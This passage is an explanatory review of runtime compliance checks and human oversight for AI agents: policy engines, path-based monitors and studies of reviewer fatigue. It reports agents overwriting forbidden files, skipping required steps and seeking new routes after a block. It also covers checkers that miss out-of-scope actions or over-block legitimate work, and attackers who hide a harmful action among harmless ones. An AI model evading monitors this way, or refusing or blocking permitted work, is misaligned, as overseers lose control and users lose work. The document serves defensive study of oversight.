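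The word "withheld" matters because if the database returned an empty field, the agent might conclude that the customer had never given a birthday and ask for it.

*Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that LinkedIn has used on its own data. In a 2024 talk, Ramu and Desai explain that the system masks query results according to the purpose of access, the data's labels and each member's preferences. Tran and colleagues report that it covers more than 20,000 table accesses a day. Like Meta's figure, this shows that the approach can run at scale, but not how often it gives the wrong answer.

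Checking every query used to be slow. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy law, cites a study in which the extra information needed for GDPR rules made three databases two to five times slower. The number of rules can be a problem too. According to *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025), 1,000 detailed access rules can add as many as 3,000 conditions to a single query.

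*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) largely avoids this overhead by rewriting each query so that the database tests the rule while it calculates the answer. A rule might require every result to combine data from more than five customers. Across five database systems, a simple rule added almost no time on average to standard test queries. If a million customers each choose their own minimum group size, the database has to test only the largest minimum, so a million such rules add about as much overhead as one.

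Summers also compared the method with using a model as the judge. Out of 1,000 attempted changes to a table, 30% broke a rule about which status an item could move to next. Both the rewritten queries and GPT-5.2 stopped all the forbidden changes and allowed all the others, but the rewritten queries were about 100 times faster, so there is little reason to use a model to apply a rule this precise.

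### One missed label

Suppose the classifier fails to label the delivery notes, where a customer has mentioned a hospital stay. The nightly job copies the unlabelled notes into the delivery list, and other jobs copy them from there into 30 more tables. If 50 agents each query those tables 200 times a day, the purpose check clears 10,000 queries a day that it should have examined. The log records them all as passes because the check is working as designed.

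An error rate per column doesn't show this, because missing a column that feeds nothing does far less harm than missing one that feeds 31 tables. The shop can use lineage to count how many tables and agents depend on each column, and have people check the most widely used ones first. The mistake of labelling a column as personal when it isn't spreads the same way. Meta warns that its misread "age" column could have needlessly restricted a whole pipeline.

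A label can also become wrong later. The notes are fairly harmless while the website's form asks for a "gate code", but if a designer changes the question to "Anything we should know?", customers will start to write about their health in the same column. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which descriptions of raw data quickly go out of date as pipelines transform it. Meta (2025) reclassifies its data every day, which should limit how long a changed column keeps its old label.

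The shop can look for missed labels by scanning derived tables with a different detector from the one used at the source. It can also add a fictional customer with an unusual name and a made-up illness, then search for both where they shouldn't appear. Once it finds a missing label, it can use lineage to list the tables to correct, but it can't recall emails that agents have already sent.

### When the gate becomes the queue

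At Bhardwaj's lower estimate of $25,000 per full check, checking 12,000 agent changes a year would cost $300 million. If each run cost three cents, the same testing would cost about $1.8 million. An organisation with expensive agents therefore has to reserve the full suite for large changes, and may not run it on a risky one-line prompt edit.

Meta (2024) reports that applying one complex purpose rule across its systems can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Its first data flow checks also used too much computing power, and several rounds of work made them ten times more efficient. Meta later replaced its detailed policy language with simple labels because engineers couldn't work out why the system had blocked them. The labels are less expressive, so more cases depend on the separate process for removing labels.

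People tend to bypass a check that is slow or often wrong. Mangtani and colleagues observe this with data access requests at Meta, which could take hours or days. When a request is refused, Meta's software now looks for a narrower form of access and approves it automatically where policy permits. This removes the wait, but no person reviews the request, so it suits low-risk data best.

An organization can spot problems with its checks by measuring how long releases wait and how many blocks people overturn. If reviewers overturn 19 out of 20 blocks, developers will reasonably assume the next one is also a mistake.

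### What a pipeline cannot check

A pipeline can check only data that passes through it. If the email agent looks up a customer on a social network, or an employee pastes a spreadsheet into the chat, the data arrives with no labels. Even inside a company, some programs process data in ways that the checking software can't track. Meta keeps the data for such programs in separate stores, the older and clumsier method that Policy Zones was meant to replace.

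Data also changes form inside an agent. It may end up in a summary, in the agent's memory or in an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text so that software can search by meaning. Mangtani and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved, and ask how a company can honour a deletion request when the data is in an embedding.

Approving an agent's request for data does not prove that every later use of the data will comply, as *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) notes about its own design. Summers's method has a similar limit, since it covers single queries and leaves sequences of actions to future work. The email agent might read a customer's address on Monday to arrange a delivery, keep it in memory, and include it in a reply to a marketing firm on Thursday. The database would have checked Monday's query correctly, but it couldn't check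 Thursday's reply because the agent would not need to query it again.

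## Checking agents while they act

The online shop's email agent is allowed to read the confidential price list, which it needs to compare quotes, and to email suppliers, which is its job. But if it reads the list and then tells one supplier "We can't pay more than 4.10 euros per unit", it may have revealed what a competing supplier charges. The email contains no personal data and looks like ordinary haggling, so a check would miss the violation unless it also considered that the agent had read the list.

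A harmless command can become a violation when an agent repeats it. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and then uploads the file again with an identical command.

An agent can also break a rule by skipping a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video. It had to validate its estimate of the car's own motion before using it to pick out moving objects. The agent skipped the validation, but its final output still passed every format check.

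To catch violations like these, software needs the agent's execution path, which is the sequence of steps the agent has taken on its task. It also needs a way to stop the next step.

### Policies that use the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent with its record, P is its path so far, and s* is its proposed next action. Σ holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can repeat any decision.

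| Example policy | Inputs it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classify data before using personal data | Path, action | 1 if the path has no classification step |
| Get approval before contacting outsiders | Agent, path, action | 1 if a high-risk agent has no approval |
| Keep confidential data inside | Path, action, shared facts | For messages to outsiders, the highest sensitivity level read so far, divided by the top level |
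| Keep two departments' data apart | All four | 1 if the agent holds data from one side and the action involves the other |
| Limit the number of steps | Path | Rises steadily to 1 at the maximum |

Suppose the shop rates the price list at level 3 out of 5 and allows 50 steps per task. The email agent has read the list and taken ten steps when it proposes to write to a supplier. The policy on confidential data gives 3/5 = 0.6, and the step limit gives 10/50 = 0.2. The framework combines them into the probability of at least one violation:

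v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

Based on this score, the policy engine lets the email through, pauses the task, or blocks the email and ends the task. During a pause, it can give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. The approval becomes a step in the path, so later checks can take it into account.

For each task, the engine keeps a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path every time. These values are quick to update, but they are coarse. Once the agent has read the price list, an email about where to park the delivery van scores as high as one about prices.

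*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a finer method, in which a monitor traces each action an agent attempts back to the events it came from. In one example, the monitor blocks an email because it derives from secret data. This method could let the email about parking go out, provided the monitor can determine that it doesn't draw on the price list. That is hard to determine when a language model writes the email with the price list in its context.

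Ordinary access control is a special case of Kaptein and colleagues' function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. The email agent may send email, so the function returns 0 for every email it sends, whatever it has read before. Instructions in a prompt don't count as policies, because they make violations less likely without evaluating or stopping anything. Policies that need only the agent's record, such as the hash comparison at registration, can run before a task starts.

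### A risk budget for all agents

The framework also sets a budget, B, for the expected sum of the final scores of all the organisation's tasks. The engine should maximise the expected value of the agents' work while staying within that budget. Kaptein and colleagues include the value of the work because an engine that blocked everything would otherwise count as perfect.

In their example, B = 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violations among the tasks running at any moment. With 500 tasks running, the average final score could be at most 0.0002. The example step limit gives a score of 0.02 after one step, so 500 tasks that had each taken one step would reach 100 times the budget.

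The mismatch arises because the scores are not really probabilities. The 0.6 measures how sensitive the price list is, and the 0.2 measures how long the agent has been working. Neither estimates how often such emails break a rule. To estimate that, the shop would need many past paths that people had labelled as compliant or not. Kaptein and colleagues say this calibration is the central open problem. They report no experiment. Two of the three work for Kyvvu, whose own engine treats its scores as indicators of severity because it lacks such data.

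Even with calibrated scores, the product formula can be wrong, because it assumes that violations of different policies are independent. If the email has a 60% chance of breaking one policy and a 20% chance of breaking another, the chance that it breaks at least one could be anything from 60% (if every email that breaks the second policy also breaks the first) to 80% (if no email breaks both).

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) show how this can change a decision in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. An agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B, and emails it to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time. If all three are independent, the chance of a leak is:

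1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 27.2%

But the tool may fail mainly on the kind of data that file A contains. In the worst case, the two files never leak at the same time, so file A's 10% and file B's 20% add up to 30%. A company that blocks anything at 30% or above would send the email under the first calculation but block it under the second.

The error can be much larger when software repeats a mistake. If the redaction tool misses 10% of names and would miss the same ones on a second run, running it twice leaves the failure rate at 10%. Treating the runs as independent would put it at 1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the risk that holds however the events are related. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster approximation that can overstate the worst case but can't understate it. The result still depends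 on correct failure rates for each tool.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. Fifty policies that each put the risk at 1% give a combined risk of 39%, which could be enough to stop the task. If all fifty estimates reflect the same uncertainty, the true risk is 1%. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that large sets of policies can block actions that no single policy would, and recommend running new policies without enforcing them at first.

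Another weakness of the budget is that it counts only the score of a task's last step. Suppose the shop's threshold is 0.7, so the email to the supplier, which scores 0.68, goes out. The agent then saves a note in the shop's own files and finishes. The policy on confidential data now gives 0, because saving a note sends nothing to outsiders. The step limit gives 11/50, so the task's final score is 0.22. The budget counts that score and leaves out the 0.68 for the email, the riskiest thing the agent did. Counting the highest score on the path instead would be an easy improvement.

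### Rules that cover several agents

Some violations don't appear in any single agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory staff's knowledge of pending deals from its traders. The advisory agent reads a deal file and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted file, even though both agents stayed within their own permissions.

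The policy engine can catch this if it keeps a ledger for the whole organisation. When the advisory agent reads the deal file, the engine marks the agent as holding data from one side of the barrier. A later request to the trading agent scores 1, and the engine blocks it.

The ledger has to be up to date when a check runs. Kyvvu's engine lets updates arrive with a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. Making every check wait for the latest update would prevent these misses but slow all the agents that share the ledger.

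It is also unclear how much of a helper agent's history its parent should inherit. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the parent should inherit at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier marks. If the shop's email agent asks a helper to summarise the price list, the email agent should count as having read the list. It is still an open question whether the helper's violations should also count against the parent's share of the budget.

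### Four data protection rules as code

A working system for one area of law is C-Trace, which Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) present in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*. It turns four principles of the GDPR into fixed-rule checks on an agent's path:

- **Consent:** before an agent uses personal data for a purpose that needs consent, the path must contain a record of consent for that purpose.
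- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be on a list that the company declared in advance.
- **Data minimisation:** a tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- **Erasure:** after a person has asked for deletion, no later step may disclose that person's details.

C-Trace sits between the agent and its model and tools. It labels each step (a message or tool call) with the kinds of data it contains and the purposes it serves, adds the step to the path, and checks the path against the rules. If the path breaks no rule, C-Trace forwards the step. Otherwise it either removes the offending data and checks again, or blocks the step. It accepts consent only from the company's consent records, never from what a customer writes in the chat.

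Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They ran each agent through 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations and 100 harmless ones. The agents did not refuse requests, so the results measure the effect of the checks rather than refusals by the model.

With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every violation and raised no false alarms. This is unsurprising, since a correct program will always find a violation that its own labels describe. Kahani and colleagues therefore tested it with errors in the labels. Removing 10% of the data labels caused missed violations, and adding wrong labels at the same rate caused false alarms.

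| Agent | Dialogues with a violation when unchecked, of 400 | Highest miss rate for any rule, 10% of labels lost | False alarms, 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 299 | 5% | 16% |
| Airline service | 238 | 7% | 8% |
| Medical records | 248 | 12% | 2% |
| Bank customer checks | 248 | 10% | 0% |

C-Trace missed up to 33% of violations of a rule when it lost a quarter of the data labels, and up to 60% when it lost half. It missed no purpose limitation violations at any level of loss, because that check doesn't use the labels. Telkamp and Hulsebos's test of detectors showed that labels are a realistic weak point.

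The comparison with Microsoft's detector Presidio shows why an agent's path matters. Presidio, which examined each step separately, stopped much of the unnecessary data collection but almost none of the uses of data without consent, because a customer's consent depends on an earlier event.

The perfect score also depends on how Kahani and colleagues interpreted the law. They asked a language model to judge a sample of the violations using only the text of the GDPR. Its judgments matched their classification in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent. A company's lawyers might well interpret the law differently. They could at least inspect the researchers' interpretation, since Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in Rego so that an auditor can run them on a stored path. The two versions gave the same results on all 720 paths that the researchers compared.

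### What other systems catch

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built one of the earlier systems, *AgentSpec*. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, start a different action, or have a model reconsider the plan.

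In one test of AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions in 25 categories. In two categories, the programs it wrote did not contain the risk. In the others, AgentSpec flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. AgentSpec's rules came from the same risk descriptions as the instructions, which probably helped. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky programs in new cases. For a household robot, o1 responded to a vague instruction about spills by banning all pouring, including watering a plant.

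AgentSpec mostly judges one proposed action at a time. Li and colleagues built VIGIL to judge the whole path. A language model translates the written rules into logical statements, and a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, compares them with the recorded steps. Li and colleagues tested four systems on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand:

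| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Li and colleagues chose runs whose violations depend on the order of steps and the data passed between them, the kind VIGIL is designed to catch. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where most violations are visible in a single action, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 and AgentSpec caught 290. A company whose rules mostly concern single actions may therefore gain little from choosing VIGIL, the more complex system.

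VIGIL's false alarms often came from mistakes in translating the rules. For example, the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving one appointment. The shop could reduce such errors by having a person approve each translated rule once.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 tasks that used published "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts for agents). It raised 44 alerts, 34 of them for real violations. In one run, an agent overwrote a file that its instructions told it never to overwrite. In another, the instructions set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors.

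The strongest recent result is Tether, published in November 2026 by Sistla and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records which files the command reads, which it changes and what it tries to send. The effects become permanent only if the rules permit them. Labels on data carry over to copies, as in Meta's Policy Zones.

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs in the test and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues tried the model-judged monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. It caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's rules in writing, it caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones.

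The 344 runs include only those in which Tether could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their two benchmarks, and 22.1% in the other, can't be settled by a fixed rule because a person or a model has to understand the content. The price email is probably such a case, since only its meaning reveals the competitor's price. A company with such cases also needs a model-judged check, which will make some errors.

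Tether also needs lists of the confidential files and the websites each task may use. Sistla and colleagues compiled these by hand from the task descriptions. The same 24 rules applied to every task, but a company with thousands of agents would have to generate the lists automatically, and nobody has measured how well that works.

Rules that lack such details do much worse. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested generic rules, which check the order of tool calls but ignore their contents, such as who receives an email, on recorded runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of this kind in which generic rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If that rate came from the first paper's test set, which has only 123 harmless runs, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 22% to 38%. Even 22% would be too high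 for a company to let these rules block actions, and every false alarm adds work for the people who handle alerts.

### When a block helps the agent finish

A check that stops an agent can also stop useful work. In Wang and colleagues' test with the household robot, AgentSpec prevented every dangerous task, but the robot completed only 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%.

Checks can also help an agent complete more tasks correctly. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline booking agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even when the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failed runs, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. The researchers added four fixed-rule checks that read the database before each change and reject forbidden changes with a reason. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed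 correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of 750 runs gave almost the same gain.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one check on cancellations, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. A check on baggage blocked 42 requests, two of them correctly. Both checks are equally consistent, so consistency doesn't show whether a rule is correct. Reddy and colleagues found the error in the baggage check only by comparing every block with the correct solution to the task.

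An agent may not find the right action after a check blocks a wrong one. On one task, the agent kept running into the same check and never finished. With the newer GPT-5.2, the checks raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, although they made the results worse on three tasks. In an online retail test, where the tools already refused forbidden requests, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the shop can build the 50-euro refund limit into the refund tool, it doesn't need a separate check.

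### Limits that adjust themselves

All of these checks use limits that somebody set in advance. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because an agent can keep to every rule while its behaviour slowly changes. They propose RiskGate, which permits an action only when

S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

S estimates how capable the agent is of acting correctly, based on its past behaviour. The next three terms estimate risks that a single action doesn't reveal, and ε is a safety margin.

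U measures drift by comparing the agent's recent actions with those from a reference period. If the email agent goes from 80% lookups and 20% emails to an even split, the measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, rises from 0 to about 0.22. SB measures whether the system treats groups of customers differently. RG covers sequences of actions. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit.

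RiskGate also summarizes an agent's condition as an index from −1 to +1 and projects the index's recent trend in a straight line. If the index is 0.4 and falls by 0.01 with each action, it will reach zero in 40 actions, and RiskGate can tighten the agent's limits before then. The automatic controls can only tighten limits or, as a last resort, switch the agent off, so a run of misleading data cannot loosen the limits.

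However, a limit that only tightens will eventually block legitimate work. The refund agent receives far more complaints after Christmas, so its behaviour changes even though nothing is wrong with it. If RiskGate tightens its limits in January, a person has to loosen them again.

The index can also hide a broken limit, because it is a weighted average, with 50% for drift, 30% for fairness and 20% for stability. If the margins are 0.9 for drift and stability but −0.2 for fairness, the agent has already broken the fairness limit, yet the index is a healthy 0.57. RiskGate therefore also tracks each limit separately. In Marín and Chaudhary's example of the repeated transfers, the index stays in the safe range, but a separate check on sequences stops the last transfer. They have written the software but not yet tested it on real agents, so how often it would raise false alarms during a busy January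 is unknown.

### Before the action or after it

The shop can run the same rules before each action or on the logs afterwards. Only a check before the action can prevent a violation. A check on the logs can alert somebody, supply evidence for an audit, and stop the agent from starting its next task. That may be enough for a duplicate refund, because the shop can ask for the money back, but not for the email to the supplier, which the shop can't recall.

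Sometimes a company has only logs to check. The shop's applicant screener, for example, runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier provides logs but no way to intercept actions, the shop can check actions only after they happen. Whether a check runs while the agent acts or afterwards, it covers only the actions that reach it.

Some rules can't be checked until the task ends. For example, an agent that must delete its temporary copy of the customer table when it has finished can't break that rule while it is still working. VIGIL checks such obligations at the end of the run, and checks prohibitions and preconditions before each step.

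Checking beforehand costs time, though usually not much:

| System | Added time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| C-Trace | About 2 microseconds per step | Testing the rules |
| AgentSpec | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check | Testing the condition |
| VIGIL | 0.27 seconds per run | The solver's decision |
| VIGIL | 4.38 seconds per run | The same, plus recording the steps and translating the rules |

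The agents in Wang and colleagues' tests took 10 to 25 seconds per task, so a check that adds a few milliseconds makes no practical difference. When checks do cause a noticeable delay, language models account for most of it. VIGIL spends 92.5% of its time translating rules, but a company could do this once and store the translations. C-Trace's figure assumes a fast way to label data, and labelling with a language model would take much longer. Pausing for human approval takes far longer than any of these checks, since the agent waits until somebody answers.

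The shop also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so that a faulty check can't block legitimate work. The shop could instead decide this for each tool, letting order lookups continue but holding refunds.

Both approaches produce logs, which can contain the data the rules protect. C-Trace, for instance, records the steps it blocks as well as those it permits. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the log in two. Auditors could search the decisions and scores freely, but only people investigating an incident could read the contents of messages.

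## What people still review and answer for

A company that automates registration, assessment and monitoring can still end up with a queue of alerts that people have to read. The number of cases escalated to people grows with how much the agents do as well as with how many agents there are.

### A million actions

In this invented example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them break a rule. The checks catch 90% of violations and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions:

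10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one in a hundred of the 1,009 alerts is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 84 hours, a day's work for eleven people. If the agents run all year, the company needs about 19 full-time reviewers.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's automated permission check on real traffic, and the check missed 17% of the actions in which the agent overstepped. At those rates, reviewers would get about 4,000 alerts a day, which would take 334 hours to review.

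The company can cut the hours in several ways:

| Change | Alerts to review | Hours | Real violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 84 | 9 |
| Higher threshold (0.01% false alarms, 70% caught) | 107 | 9 | 7 |
| Grouping into 60 batches, ten minutes each | 1,009 | 10 | 9 |
| Random sample of one alert in ten | 101 | 8 | about 1 |
| Checking only the riskiest 5% of actions | 56 | 5 | about 6 |

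Raising the threshold removes most false alarms but loses two real alerts. Removing false alarms without losing real alerts requires a better check. One that still caught 90% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 109 alerts.

Grouping lets one reviewer handle alerts about the same rule and tool together, which works well when a single outdated table has caused 300 of them. But if one of 300 flagged emails to couriers mentions a customer's hospital stay, a reviewer who dismisses the whole group also dismisses the alert about that email.

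A random sample of alerts shows roughly what share is real, but it is a poor way to catch violations because it would miss all nine on about 39% of days.

Checking only payments, deletions and messages to outsiders takes the least time. If these actions include seven of the ten violations, as assumed in the table, nobody looks for the other three. The software would still have to record the remaining 95% of actions, because an ordinary email can be a leak if the agent has already read a confidential price list.

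Claude Code instead has the agent look for a safer route when the check blocks an action. The software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This saves a lot of reviewing, but people see few of the attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, and the check may not recognise the next one.

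### How often people catch a bad action

The 84-hour figure depends on the assumption that reviewers always decide correctly. Approval fatigue and automation bias make that unlikely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

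Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures on reviewer fatigue. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

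Anthropic published these results to explain why it was switching customers to auto mode, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. People guarding their own database would probably look harder. Judging by these results, though, a tired reviewer would still add little to auto mode. The testers and auto mode together would have caught 943 commands, just six more than auto mode alone.

In ordinary use, customers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most requests are surely harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. Still, the contrast suggests that people review a whole plan more closely than one command in a long series.

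People aren't necessarily more careful when software flags an action for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. For one group, a model reviewed every action first and sent only the doubtful ones, including all seven, to the participants for a decision. They approved the seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action themselves.

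A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided on every action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when asked, they usually said yes. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want a lounge pass. A company's reviewer has less justification for approving an exception, because the reviewer usually lacks the authority to waive the rule.

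Errors that look like finished work are even harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they failed and 10.8 minutes on those where they succeeded.

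A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record of steps that an agent shows its user and tested the new version on twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

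Other research finds much weaker automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and measured rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. People rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 pathology assessments (about 7%) and fixed a mistake after correct advice in 29.

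The pathology experts had made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which people approving an agent's commands rarely do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work. People reviewing agents tend to have both disadvantages, because they start with no opinion and have to investigate to form one.

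### More review, less safety

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more violations through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability *r* depends on the number of cases already handled, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of cases exceeds its capacity. Each case beyond that lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 and a difficult set of 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the software escalated everything, compared with 22% when it escalated 72% of the actions.

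Turan assumed the shape of this curve, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers tire this way, though Anthropic's figures suggest something similar. Applying the formula to the invented company gives a rough estimate of what reviewers would miss. Eleven reviewers would each read about 92 alerts, and with a capacity of 50 they would recognise about seven of the nine real violations. The checks missed a tenth violation, so about three of the day's ten would go through.

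An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful action under harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly using three indicators. The first is the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that reviewers reject or change. A very low rate may mean they are approving everything. The second is response time, since very quick decisions can come from fatigue or automation bias. The third is whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

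The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for using response time, because people who missed a defect had spent about half as long on the task. The override rate is harder to interpret. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be careless or supervising a very good agent. Reviewers who know the company is tracking the rate can also reject a few harmless actions to look attentive.

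Sending reviewers fewer and clearer requests should help more than tracking statistics on their fatigue. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions, with short requests that state the risk. For the riskiest actions, reviewers can be required to write a justification before deciding. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, follows much of this advice. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language, and asks again if a previously approved command looks suspicious.

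*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows why the explanations are useful. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains. Permanent permissions are more worrying, because permission for every Python command allows almost anything. Tencent's second check on suspicious commands is therefore essential, but the company's case study gives no figures on how well the check works.

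At the recruitment company X0PA, recruiters see the matching score and the reasons behind each ranking, and they can override the ranking. They can check the reasons, but seeing them could also reassure recruiters too easily, as the agent's reasonable-looking process did in the research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening. For X0PA's customers, this would mean reading some of the low-ranked applications as well as the agent's reasons for ranking them low.

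### Models that check other agents

A language model can read every action and doesn't get tired, so many companies will want one to handle alerts before people see them. IMDA lists monitoring agents with other agents as one option. Anthropic's test is strong evidence for this approach, at least for commands that look dangerous by themselves.

The same kind of check does much worse when an action is harmful only because of a rule that nobody has written down. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on routine maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of such out-of-scope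 actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. The stronger model for Codex allowed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one allowed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but it refused to give a verdict on the doubtful cases, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Opus 5.5 also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

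Asking a second model for its opinion helps less than it might seem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they become more alike as models improve. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of violations and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

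p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

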